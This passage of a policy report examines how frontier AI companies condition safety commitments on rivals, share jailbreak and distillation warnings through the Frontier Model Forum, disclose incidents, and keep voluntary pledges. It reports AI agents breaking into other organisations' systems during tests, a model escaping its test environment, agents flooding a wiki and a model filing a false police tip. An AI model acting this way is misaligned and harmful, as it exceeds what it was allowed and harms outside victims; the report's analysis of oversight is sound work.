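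Anthropic's defence depends on a careful company doing more good at the front of the field than behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks their spread to other companies does little to make up for a faster race. But the old promise had a weakness too, because if Anthropic had paused alone and its rivals had caught up within a few months, it might have lost its influence without making the world much safer.

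### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework uses milder language. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. In the February 2025 version, Google warned more explicitly that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That version had no conditions comparable to OpenAI's, such as a duty to announce the change.

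In Meta's February 2025 framework, the definition of danger depends on rivals' models. Its most serious category covers models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Once another company's model offers the same help, Meta's no longer enables the attack uniquely, so the threshold can move without anyone invoking a competitor clause.

OpenAI and Anthropic guard against this in some of their thresholds by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 therefore cannot make a later model look less dangerous by these measures, although either company may still require weaker safeguards for that model.

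### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter committed the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This was its oldest conditional promise, and it went much further than a pause. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

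The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise. However, press reports noted that the promise was missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April. Euronews (2026) reported that, under the new principles, OpenAI is instead expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

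The promise would be hard to apply today even if OpenAI still stood by it. OpenAI would have to decide that a direct competitor shared its values, was careful enough and was likely to finish first. With several companies so closely matched, it could nearly always find a reason to say that a competitor didn't meet one of these conditions.

### How one lax release can spread

A clause like OpenAI's protects a careful company from losing customers over precautions that no longer prevent much harm. It may also be more honest than a strict promise that the company would abandon under pressure, but these clauses cause problems when every company has one.

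Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each receives 100 harmful requests. Three companies block 99 each and the fourth blocks 50, so 53 requests succeed in total. The three careful companies then relax their safeguards until they block only 60 each. Each still blocks more than the fourth company, but 170 requests now succeed.

The effect of relaxing safeguards depends partly on who is making the requests. A determined criminal would have gone to the fourth company anyway, so the other three have made little difference by relaxing theirs. But many people use whichever model they already have, and some would give up after a refusal, so each company's safeguards still matter for them. Each company's safeguards also matter for accidents. If an AI agent breaks out of one company's test environment, another company's poor security does not make the damage any smaller. The case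 for lowering safeguards is therefore strongest when the risk is misuse by skilled attackers and weakest when the risk is a model acting against its developer's wishes.

Mistakes can start the same process even if no company is careless. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 90 points, but each underestimates the other's by 10 and is content to stay 5 points above its estimate of its rival. The first thinks its rival is at 80 and drops to 85. The second then thinks the first is at 75 and drops to 80, and so on. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is meant to prevent this, but it would work much better if someone other than a competitor confirmed them.

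### Promises to tighten

A company can also promise to be more careful if its rivals are. A promise such as "We will pause if the others pause" suits companies in an assurance game. The second row of Anthropic's commitments comes closest, although it covers safeguards as well as pauses.

One careless company can defeat this kind of promise too. Anthropic's condition requires strong evidence about all competitors with highly capable models, so a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its commitment. Promises to pause have another problem, which is that someone has to go first. If three companies each promise to pause once the other two have, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. They need a common starting date, or one company willing to pause first for a limited time.

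| What the clause needs | To lower safeguards after a lax release | To tighten when rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| A shared measure | A way to tell that the rival's model is as dangerous and its safeguards are weaker | A common standard for safeguards, or an agreed list of the work that must stop |
| Visibility | Evidence about one model, which outsiders can often test after release | Evidence about every relevant company, including its training and internal use |
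| A trigger that nobody can read at will | Outside confirmation that the lax release happened | A list of the companies that count, and a date or event that starts the pause |

A rival's bad release is usually public, while its restraint takes place mostly inside the company. Evidence for lowering safeguards is therefore easier to get than evidence for raising them. If companies adopted clauses for both without better ways to check on each other, they would probably use the clauses for lowering safeguards more often.

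Developers also do not yet have a shared measure of AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, for several months, produces new generations of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress, if AI plausibly helped to cause the doubling. The same model could cross one threshold and not the other. Anthropic has also revised its definition twice since February 2026, in April and July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to apply. The revisions may well be improvements, but they make it hard for a rival to base its own promise on Anthropic's threshold.

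Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, as a basis for shared thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on this measure. Published scores could help companies compare their models' capabilities if they test on the same text, but the scores would not measure their safeguards. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

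### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No company is known to have invoked a release rule that depends on what rivals do. In July 2026, Anthropic's policy still described the situation the company feared as one that had not arisen. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its main clause about rivals, but it could consider rivals in its ordinary reviews without announcing that.

The best opportunity so far to invoke such a rule probably came in August 2026, when GLM-5.3 was released with open weights, strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards. OpenAI could have argued that its own cybersecurity safeguards now mattered less, but within weeks it applied stricter ones to Astra, perhaps because Astra was more capable or because OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

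The pauses of 2026 did not depend on rivals' conduct either. OpenAI slowed its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, though it said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In November Anthropic, which nine months earlier had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause, stopped the general release of new advanced models without waiting for anyone else, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

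## Sharing information about threats and failures

A company that promises to be as careful as its rivals needs to know what they are doing. Leading developers have had a private channel for exchanging safety information since March 2025, but it mainly carries warnings about dangerous capabilities and attacks on models. Companies have been slower to reveal their own failures. Several of the 2026 accidents became public only after a victim, journalist or outside researcher noticed them.

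### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what they could share and what legal protection they needed. They also held some trial briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

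Shared information has to fit one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way to poison training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and a company can share what it knows about the attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, advanced hacking and acting autonomously.

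If Google finds a jailbreak that makes models help with a biological weapon, it can share the jailbreak as a vulnerability through the Forum's system. The system is meant to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Teams at other members that work on that risk then receive the jailbreak. They can test their own models against it and train them to resist it, but they cannot use what they learn to improve their products in other ways. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security.

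The Forum has not explained publicly who decides whether an item qualifies, whether all six companies receive every item, or how quickly they receive it. It has also not described any duty for companies to report what they did with a warning, or any penalty for misusing one.

The agreement partly fills a gap in the Partnership on AI's guidance, whose baseline gave a company no reason to warn its competitors. But only Forum members take part, so it leaves out xAI, the Chinese developers and the services that host open models. None of the three categories covers release plans or the overall strength of a company's safeguards. A company could share every jailbreak it found without revealing how often its safeguards fail, so the agreement does not provide the evidence needed for a promise to match rivals' safeguards.

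### What the companies have shared

The companies have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker. In May, the Forum reported that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

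The Forum has not said how many items companies have shared, or given an example of a problem that a company fixed as a result. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish a yearly count, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, without helping attackers. For now, the evidence that the agreement works comes from an organisation that the participating companies fund.

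A more visible result is the common scale for rating jailbreaks in Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which the Forum opened for comment until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out that the scale closely resembles the one Anthropic began drafting after the dispute over Fable 5. Both use the same four criteria, and the Forum's version scores each from 0 to 3. The attacker's gain in capability matters most because it limits how high or low the overall rating can go.

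Such a scale could settle some arguments over which warnings are urgent. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious their findings are and set their own timetables for repairs. But like Meta's definition of danger, the scale depends on what other tools already offer, so a jailbreak could get a lower score after a rival releases a model with lax safeguards. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give similar ratings.

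### Sharing, reporting and response

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between three activities that people often treat as the same thing: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The examples in the last row are based on a hypothetical case in which a company's AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails.

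| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
| Who | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company to an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing damage |
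| Example | The company warns other developers about the flaw | An attacker uses the flaw to break into a business, and the company notifies the regulator | The company switches off email access and helps the business recover |

According to the Frontier Model Forum's slides for a workshop in the same month, the Forum handles only the first of these, between its members, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. It thinks near misses and minor incidents usually belong in voluntary channels. If the law required a report about every anomaly, regulators might miss the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if telling each other about a problem automatically creates a duty to report it.

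Both arguments are reasonable, but they also suit the Forum's members, which would have to file the reports. Near misses are often the best warning of a serious accident. If six companies discuss them only with each other, regulators cannot tell whether accidents are becoming more likely, and other developers may repeat the same mistakes.

### Cooperation against copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that they were sharing information about Chinese competitors that copy their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can gain many of the teacher's abilities at much lower cost. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum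 declined to comment.

Distillation is a normal technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that people largely accept distillation even when outside researchers do it with a company's model, provided those researchers are not building a commercial rival. The three companies object to "adversarial" distillation, which breaks their terms of service. They hope that comparing what they see will help them recognise it sooner, identify who is responsible and stop them.

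Developers have both safety and financial reasons to combat model copying. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that a copy may have the original model's core capabilities without its safeguards, and that if the copier publishes the weights, anyone can use the copy. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a Bloomberg story published in full by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation.

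Sharing warnings is easier than most cooperation because each company has only a small incentive to free-ride. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of six companies finds one flaw that affects them all. Writing a warning takes the sender 1 unit of staff time and saves each of the other five companies 2 units. If everyone shares, each company saves 10 units and spends 1, for a net gain of 9. A company that keeps quiet while the others share gains 10, only 1 more than if it had shared.

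Now suppose the warning is about a copier. The sender also gains when its rivals block that copier, because a copier blocked by one company can turn to another, and a cheap imitation would take customers from all of them. If that benefit is also worth 2, a company that shares gains 11 and one that keeps quiet still gains 10, so sharing is the best choice whatever the others do. No company has to delay a model or trust its rivals to delay theirs, and the main losers are competitors outside the group.

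Even so, the results have been limited. In April the companies were still unsure how much they could share under antitrust law. Five months later, American developers were warning the authorities about increasingly sophisticated copying (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than large numbers of requests from their own accounts.

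### Why companies hold back

Most safety information is harder to share than a warning about a copier. A detailed report on a jailbreak may reveal how the company's safeguards work, and a warning about a dangerous capability may show rivals what an unreleased model can do. The Forum's rules on permitted use offer only limited protection, because an engineer who has read a warning cannot forget it when working on something else.

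Written warnings also create legal risk because they show that a company knew about a problem, which a court could later hold against it. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents. A company that expects such requests may prefer to put less in writing.

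Companies also worry about which laws apply to sharing information. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, asked Congress to clarify what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and when the government might have to publish information that companies had given it voluntarily. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a new centre for sharing and analysing information. Meserole argued that building on existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions, though the Forum has an interest in this because it runs one of those channels.

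Embarrassment and free-riding are harder to fix by law. A company that admits a failure may lose customers, while a rival that discloses nothing can learn from the admission and look safer. Disclosure has been very uneven. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR used an AI agent to search public documents for cases of models misbehaving. It found 24 described in enough detail, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared only two more, both anonymously. Counting public incidents would therefore make Anthropic look like the most dangerous developer, even though it may just have disclosed more than the others.

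Aviation reduced some of these problems by giving reports to a neutral body. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976 and has received more than two million reports. It removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and people who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The number of reports shows that people are willing to use the system, but it does not measure how many accidents the system has prevented. Unlike airlines and pilots in NASA's system, the Forum's members pay for the body that handles their information, and the arrangement is for companies rather than individual employees who notice something wrong.

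### Public disclosures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies had to decide whether to admit serious failures. In each of the first three cases, models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests.

| Company | Date of disclosure | What came first | What the company did not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent had attacked it | One of the two models involved |
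| Anthropic | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests | The three organisations affected |
| Meta | 5 August | The Information, a news outlet, had reported the incident | The model, the organisation affected and the date of the test |

OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs, found the three incidents by the next day and published them within a week. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might not have found out for much longer.

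The evidence that one disclosure prompted the next is weaker after that. Anthropic encouraged other developers to check their own tests, and Meta's admission came six days later. But Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* notes that Meta was confirming a press report, so it may have had little choice. Google has also acknowledged an incident. OpenAI's admission was not entirely voluntary either. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face had publicly described the attack the week before, without knowing whose model was behind it.

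Anthropic and Meta had used the same outside testing company, Irregular, which told Reuters that Meta's incident involved exactly the same problem as Anthropic's. A quick private warning is most useful when one supplier's mistake affects several customers, as it did here. But a badly configured test does not clearly fit any of the Forum's three categories, and neither company has said whether it used the Forum to warn others. Irregular planned to publish a paper on how to run such tests safely, which would also reach developers outside the Forum.

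Less serious incidents took longer to become public. In early September, the public learned from independent researchers that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling a wiki with messages fit neither category well. The Forum wants to leave lesser incidents like this one to voluntary channels.

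OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour, and told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting it (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). By late September the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected.

Anthropic also continued to disclose incidents, but not always quickly or completely. On 9 October it revealed that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, twelve weeks earlier, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In another October case, Anthropic did not name the websites involved, but two people told The New York Times that the company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department (quoted in Willison, 2026).

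A company can also miss its own failures. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the 141,006 test runs, and the search missed a set of records that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found those records in August while collecting material for METR to review.

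## Joint pledges and how far companies have kept them

Companies mostly set their own standards for how soon to admit an accident or whether to publish a test result. In a joint pledge, several companies publicly accept the same minimum standard, so outsiders can compare their conduct and critics can cite the pledge when a company falls short of it.

A pledge changes what companies do only if breaking it carries a penalty. In the worked example of two companies with nearly finished models, bad publicity can be that penalty, provided it outweighs what a company gains by releasing early. A breach brings bad publicity only if somebody notices it, so a pledge's effect depends heavily on what outsiders can see.

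Four pledges matter most for frontier models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all of them.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Test models, protect weights, share information, report publicly | None; in effect until regulation covers the same issues | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; hold a model back if its risks stay too high | February 2025 for the framework | None |
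| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None | None in law; each company's board oversees its own controls |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, with six governments | Independent evaluation, public results, early warnings, a way to shut models down | None | None |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these pledges at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the pledge's eight commitments, the companies would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, guard unreleased weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could do,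 study risks to society, and use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, and it gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the level a new model had to exceed. It therefore applied to no product available when the first companies signed. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, which made more sense for companies that were not at the frontier. President Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called the commitments "a promising step" and said managing the risks would take new laws and oversight.

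The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, were narrower but in one respect much stronger. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The signatories included xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, none of which had signed the White House pledge.

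The Seoul commitments are the closest that rival developers have come to a joint promise to hold models back, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since changed their frameworks to take rivals' conduct into account. That is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the commitments, though a company that rewrites its own thresholds has not clearly violated their wording.

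### The two pledges of autumn 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page document, including the four layers that each company promised to set up.

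The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members receives all the reports.

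The part about hacking is the easiest to test from outside, because a break-in usually has a victim who can report it. The rest is mostly about process. The external auditor has to establish whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They promised instead to meet regularly and develop standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

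The Accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg already held that position when he rejected industry-wide coordination, which may explain why Meta could sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

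Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed. One press report counts Japan as an endorser, but *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, lists it among the countries whose leaders took part and not among the six that signed.

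The Paris Call promises the public more than the Accord does. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers agreed to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to stop the models. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

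A public repository would address a problem with companies' accident disclosures, which were hard to compare because the company that published most looked worst. If every signatory reported the same tests in the same format, a company that reported nothing would stand out more than one with a bad result. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, describes the promise on evaluation as permission for "some independent testing", which leaves developers free to choose many of the tests and their timing.

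### How companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether companies keep such promises. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company earned one point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

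Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. One commitment, for example, is a general promise to empower safety teams, advance privacy and protect children, with no indication of how much would be enough.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

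| What companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56% of companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 companies |
| Test models for every danger on the pledge's list | 2 companies |
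| Help citizens understand the technology | No company |

Companies did best on commitments that suited their business. Every company published a description of its model's abilities, which also serves as advertising. The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly due to the scoring method, which automatically gave full marks to companies without audio or image models. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

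The poor result on securing model weights is more worrying. Eleven companies earned no points, including Meta, which publishes the weights of its main models anyway. Some of the others may have had good security without disclosing it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so a company can evidently publish something about its security without showing attackers how to get past it.

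These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have broken a commitment or may have kept it without publishing evidence. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

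The scores also aren't evidence that the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, companies would have earned much of the 53% without any pledge. A fairer test would compare each company before and after it signed, but nobody seems to have collected the evidence for that in 2023.

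### The Seoul deadline and the Safety Index

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one way, because they had a deadline and resulted in published documents. In March 2025, about a month after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, compared with 20 signatories. One of the twelve, xAI, had produced only a draft in February and did not finish it until August. So a little over half of the signatories met the deadline or came close.

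The Paris summit gave the other companies little reason to hurry. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the hosts had turned their attention to investment, and companies' safety frameworks were discussed at side events in hotels around the city.

Counting frameworks also treats vague ones the same as strict ones. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, tries to judge quality in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public sources and a company questionnaire, and outside experts used this evidence to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that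 people can no longer control.

These grades look much worse than the scores on the White House commitments, where OpenAI earned 83% and Meta 67%. Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company did what it had promised, while the Institute's panel assessed whether what it did was adequate. A company can therefore keep most of a weak promise and still deserve a poor grade. But the grades depend more on the graders' judgement, and an organisation with strong views on the subject chose both the questions and the panel.

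### A model released before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It described the release as experimental and said that a report would follow once the model was generally available, though anyone could already use it. Google published a short model card on 16 April and a longer technical report after that.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model. Both sides had a case, because Google had promised to be open about its safety work and, under the White House pledge, to report on every significant new model, but neither pledge set a deadline for reporting or addressed experimental releases.

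The delay mattered because outsiders use such reports to decide whether a model is safe enough to rely on, and they were making that decision without one during those three weeks. Yet a scale like that of Wang and colleagues gives a report the same point whether it comes three weeks late or on the first day. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. A sentence in each company's pledge could have settled these disputes by specifying when a report was due and which models needed one.

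The letter also illustrates the uses and limits of pledges. Google had broken no law, and without the Seoul text the parliamentarians would have had only their own opinion to set against the company's. But they could not make Google do anything, and the report had already been public for months when they wrote.

### Progress under the 2026 pledges

Neither of the newer pledges requires companies to tell the public what they have done to keep it. Under the Accord, auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board. As of early December 2026, none of the Accord's six signatories was known to have published an audit carried out under it. The Paris signatories had had less than a month to start on their repository.

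The companies that signed the Accord had agreed to meet and develop common standards, but two months later Brockman, who had signed for OpenAI, and Altman still did not know whether other laboratories' standards matched their own. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, a bigger step than either pledge required.

Based on the failures of 2023, Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments specify precisely the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, suit the kind of company making them, and be publicly verifiable. They suggested, for instance, that each signatory report publicly after six months what it had done for each commitment and what it would have done anyway. On that schedule, the first reports would be due in late March 2027 for the Accord and in May for the Paris Call.

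The Accord follows the second recommendation better than the 2023 pledge does, because it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models and has far fewer signatories. It follows the first and third poorly. The Paris Call is stronger on public evidence, at least as written, but its topics range from chemical weapons to whistleblowers, and it covers companies as different as OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters.

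A third American scheme is worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether companies are following it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems, but three months later its terms were still secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations urged Trump to publish it.

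### Whether a broken pledge is deception

A voluntary promise can have indirect legal force in the United States, even if no law required the company to make it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

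The closest precedents concern privacy. American companies could once receive personal data from Europe by declaring that they followed a set of principles called Safe Harbor, and later another called Privacy Shield. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. It also acted against Facebook for breaking promises to users about their data, which led to an order in 2012 and a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that order.

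An AI company that announced an independent audit under the Accord and never arranged one would be in a similar position. The Accord presents its four layers as a reason for customers and the public to have confidence in the technology, so the companies can hardly argue that they were addressing only the president. A claim that controls are "robust" would be much harder to challenge, because courts tend to treat such words as opinion. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to people who bought the product, and many of the people a rogue agent might harm have never bought anything from its developer.

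The remedy would probably be modest at first, because the FTC can't usually fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Enforcement also faces a political obstacle, since the president appoints the commissioners and signed the Accord himself. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and don't need the FTC's permission. California's SB 53 more specifically forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

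Deception law can be enforced only against companies that made a clear promise, so a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less or to use words that nobody could prove false. The Accord's wording appears to reflect such advice.

### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Supporters of pledges see them as a first draft of regulation. Companies try out a practice while it is voluntary, governments learn which parts work, and legislators then have something to copy. There is decent evidence for this. The Seoul pledge made safety frameworks normal for leading developers, and SB 53 later made them compulsory for large developers in California. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the drafts of the EU's code of practice contained "promising advances" in managing the risks of frontier models, at a time when the Paris summit had largely moved away from the subject.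 The Accord mentions possibly turning its four layers into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

Critics answer that a pledge lets a government appear to be acting. The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and more than three years later Congress had passed no such law. The timing of the Accord also fits this reading. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that, a week before the Accord, 20 countries had called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The same day as that call, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The six companies then signed a page of promises that they would carry out themselves.

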